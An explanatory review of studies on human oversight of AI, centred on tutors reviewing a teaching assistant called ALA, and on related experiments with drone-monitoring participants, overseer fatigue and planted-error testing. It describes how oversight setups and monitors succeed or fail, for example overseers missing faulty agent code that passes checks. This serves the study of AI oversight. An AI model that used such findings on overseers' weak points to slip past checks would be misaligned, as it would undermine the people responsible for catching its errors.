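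### Six changes in week nine

After the first workshop, the researchers made five additions to the tutors' software and one change to ALA itself. All six took effect in week 9.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations by features such as length | Seven valued the control, but the work was still repetitive |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | One used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
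| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | One valued the comments but wanted them more often |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | It created "a sense of community", and some wanted to include students |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student in a conversation | Some used it to correct problems directly, but students could not reply |
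| Revised system prompt | Changed ALA's behaviour in line with earlier feedback | Tutors saw more purpose in the work and wanted continuous changes |

For the last change, the researchers rewrote ALA's system prompt to address recurring themes in the tutors' feedback, mainly by instructing ALA to keep its explanations of context short and to give less revealing hints. This was the only time in the three months that the tutors' feedback changed the assistant.

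Tutors did not always use the new tools as intended. One used student messaging to write feedback about particular replies from ALA, because the normal form covered only the whole conversation. Before peer sharing existed, tutors had been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels. An official tool can replace such habits with something the university controls. However, the researchers warn that closer contact with students makes individual students more visible to their tutors.

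Between the two workshops, mastery ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for one. But in the second workshop, all eight still had doubts about the effect of their feedback. The wording of the questionnaire may explain this. Its three mastery questions covered whether the task showed tutors how well they were doing, whether others gave them feedback, and whether they had clear goals. The new inbox provided feedback from others, so ratings could rise even if tutors still did not know whether they were improving ALA.

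The results for relatedness showed the opposite pattern. Tutors spoke warmly about peer sharing, but all except one rated the task as no more relational than before. The researchers suggest that some contact with colleagues made tutors more aware of how little contact they had with students. The two questions covered whether the work affected other people's lives and whether it gave tutors a chance to get to know others. A simpler explanation for the ratings may be that the task added few such chances, because the tutors already met every week and the students remained anonymous.

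### Who decided what ALA should do

Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens cannot make up for a system whose behaviour isn't linked to its overseers' feedback. They think that when tutors never see such a link, the oversight arrangement itself is at fault.

The tutors could propose rules but had no final say over them. The lecturer decided whether their feedback could affect students, and the researchers decided which comments would become instructions. Editing a system prompt takes minutes, so the delay in changing ALA was a choice. It was defensible because the tutors disagreed with each other. If ALA had changed after every comment, one tutor might have made its hints more detailed and another might have cut them back the next day.

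Someone therefore had to combine the tutors' opinions, and choosing recurring themes favours complaints that many people share. If only one tutor had noticed that ALA explained a statistical test wrongly, that complaint might have been left out, although it would have mattered more than the length of the hints. The researchers recognise that combining conflicting judgements is a decision about values.

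They also say that a screen can display an agreed standard, show tutors where they disagree and give them a place to argue about it. But the teaching team, or whoever is responsible for ALA, has to decide what it should do. Otherwise the decision is left to whichever tutor happens to open the conversation.

A lecturer acting as rule owner could have read the feedback every two weeks, decided how much a hint should reveal, and told tutors which suggestions had been adopted and why others had not. Even a refusal would have shown tutors that someone had read their feedback. DEC's problem reports at least reached people whose job was to correct the rules, although the plant supervisors may not have heard what happened to the reports.

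Part of the researchers' conclusion hardly depends on the size of the study, since no display can show an effect that does not exist. They have much weaker evidence that regular changes to ALA would have made the job satisfying, mainly what tutors expected and how they spoke after a single revision. All six changes arrived together, there was no comparison group, and the tutors used the new version for only about three weeks at the busy end of the lecture period. The researchers were also judging the success of changes they had designed themselves.

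Better software might still have helped more, since the study describes no feature that showed tutors which of their comments had shaped the new prompt. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give one group of tutors this feature and revise the prompt once, while another group keeps the old screen and has the prompt revised every fortnight.

The stakes were also low, because a student who got a poor hint from ALA could ask a tutor. Overseers of medical software might find repetitive work more meaningful, or more stressful, because an error could hurt someone. The tutors also met students in their other work, so the researchers expect isolation to matter more to people who only do oversight.

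### Whether a better job catches more errors

Neither study measured whether people with better jobs catch more errors. Even counting ALA's errors would have been difficult, because the tutors had no agreed standard for a good answer. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have improved overseers' jobs and then measured how many of a system's mistakes they found.

The closest study is a drone experiment by some of the same researchers. In *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated drone through ten emergencies. They had seven seconds to pick an action, such as landing or flying higher, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024). Some could choose from all six actions, while for others an AI had blocked all but four, two or one.

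Participants who had only one action available made more correct decisions than the rest, but felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful. Their accuracy is unsurprising, because that action was always the right one in the nine rounds that counted. The experiment shows that removing choices can make work feel worse, but it doesn't measure how well people catch an AI's mistakes.

Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made more correct decisions. Accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each extra point on the seven-point autonomy scale. Finding the task meaningful or enjoyable had no such link with accuracy.

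Successful oversight may have led participants to report more autonomy, rather than autonomy improving their oversight. They learned after every decision whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two autonomy questions was whether they could prevent crashes independently. Someone who had just saved four drones in a row would be more likely to say yes.

In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with only one available action felt less morally responsible for it than the others did. This fits Sterz and colleagues' view that responsibility requires causal power. An employer with very reliable software might reduce accidents by removing the overseer's choices, but it could not then fairly blame the overseer for the remaining accidents.

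In another study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy made little difference to people who rated answers without AI help. They were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a gap that could easily be chance. Money is only one motivator, but the result suggests that wanting to do well is not enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked an AI's labels on tables of emissions data showed a weak tendency to underreport errors to save work. This gives some support to a tutor's request for a quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with written comments only where needed.

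A larger survey, reported in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,488 American workers. According to Fortune (2026), those whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Some also said they made more small mistakes when mentally exhausted. The survey relied on workers' own accounts of their mistakes and did not test whether they missed the AI's errors.

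People's confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it visibly failed, but they often missed the fault and remained highly confident when the code passed the available checks. The tutors' higher mastery ratings are therefore not evidence that they had become better at judging ALA.

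*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests testing users of AI agents with planted errors, as security screening already does with its operators. Researchers could run this test for several months on two groups of overseers, only one of which has regular feedback and a say over the rules, and compare the groups' error detection and job satisfaction. If one group caught 60% of the errors and the other 70%, the researchers would need roughly 350 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of confirming the difference, and more if some overseers were much better than others. Eight tutors with a total of 480 required reviews could not provide enough data, so the experiment would need a much larger workplace.
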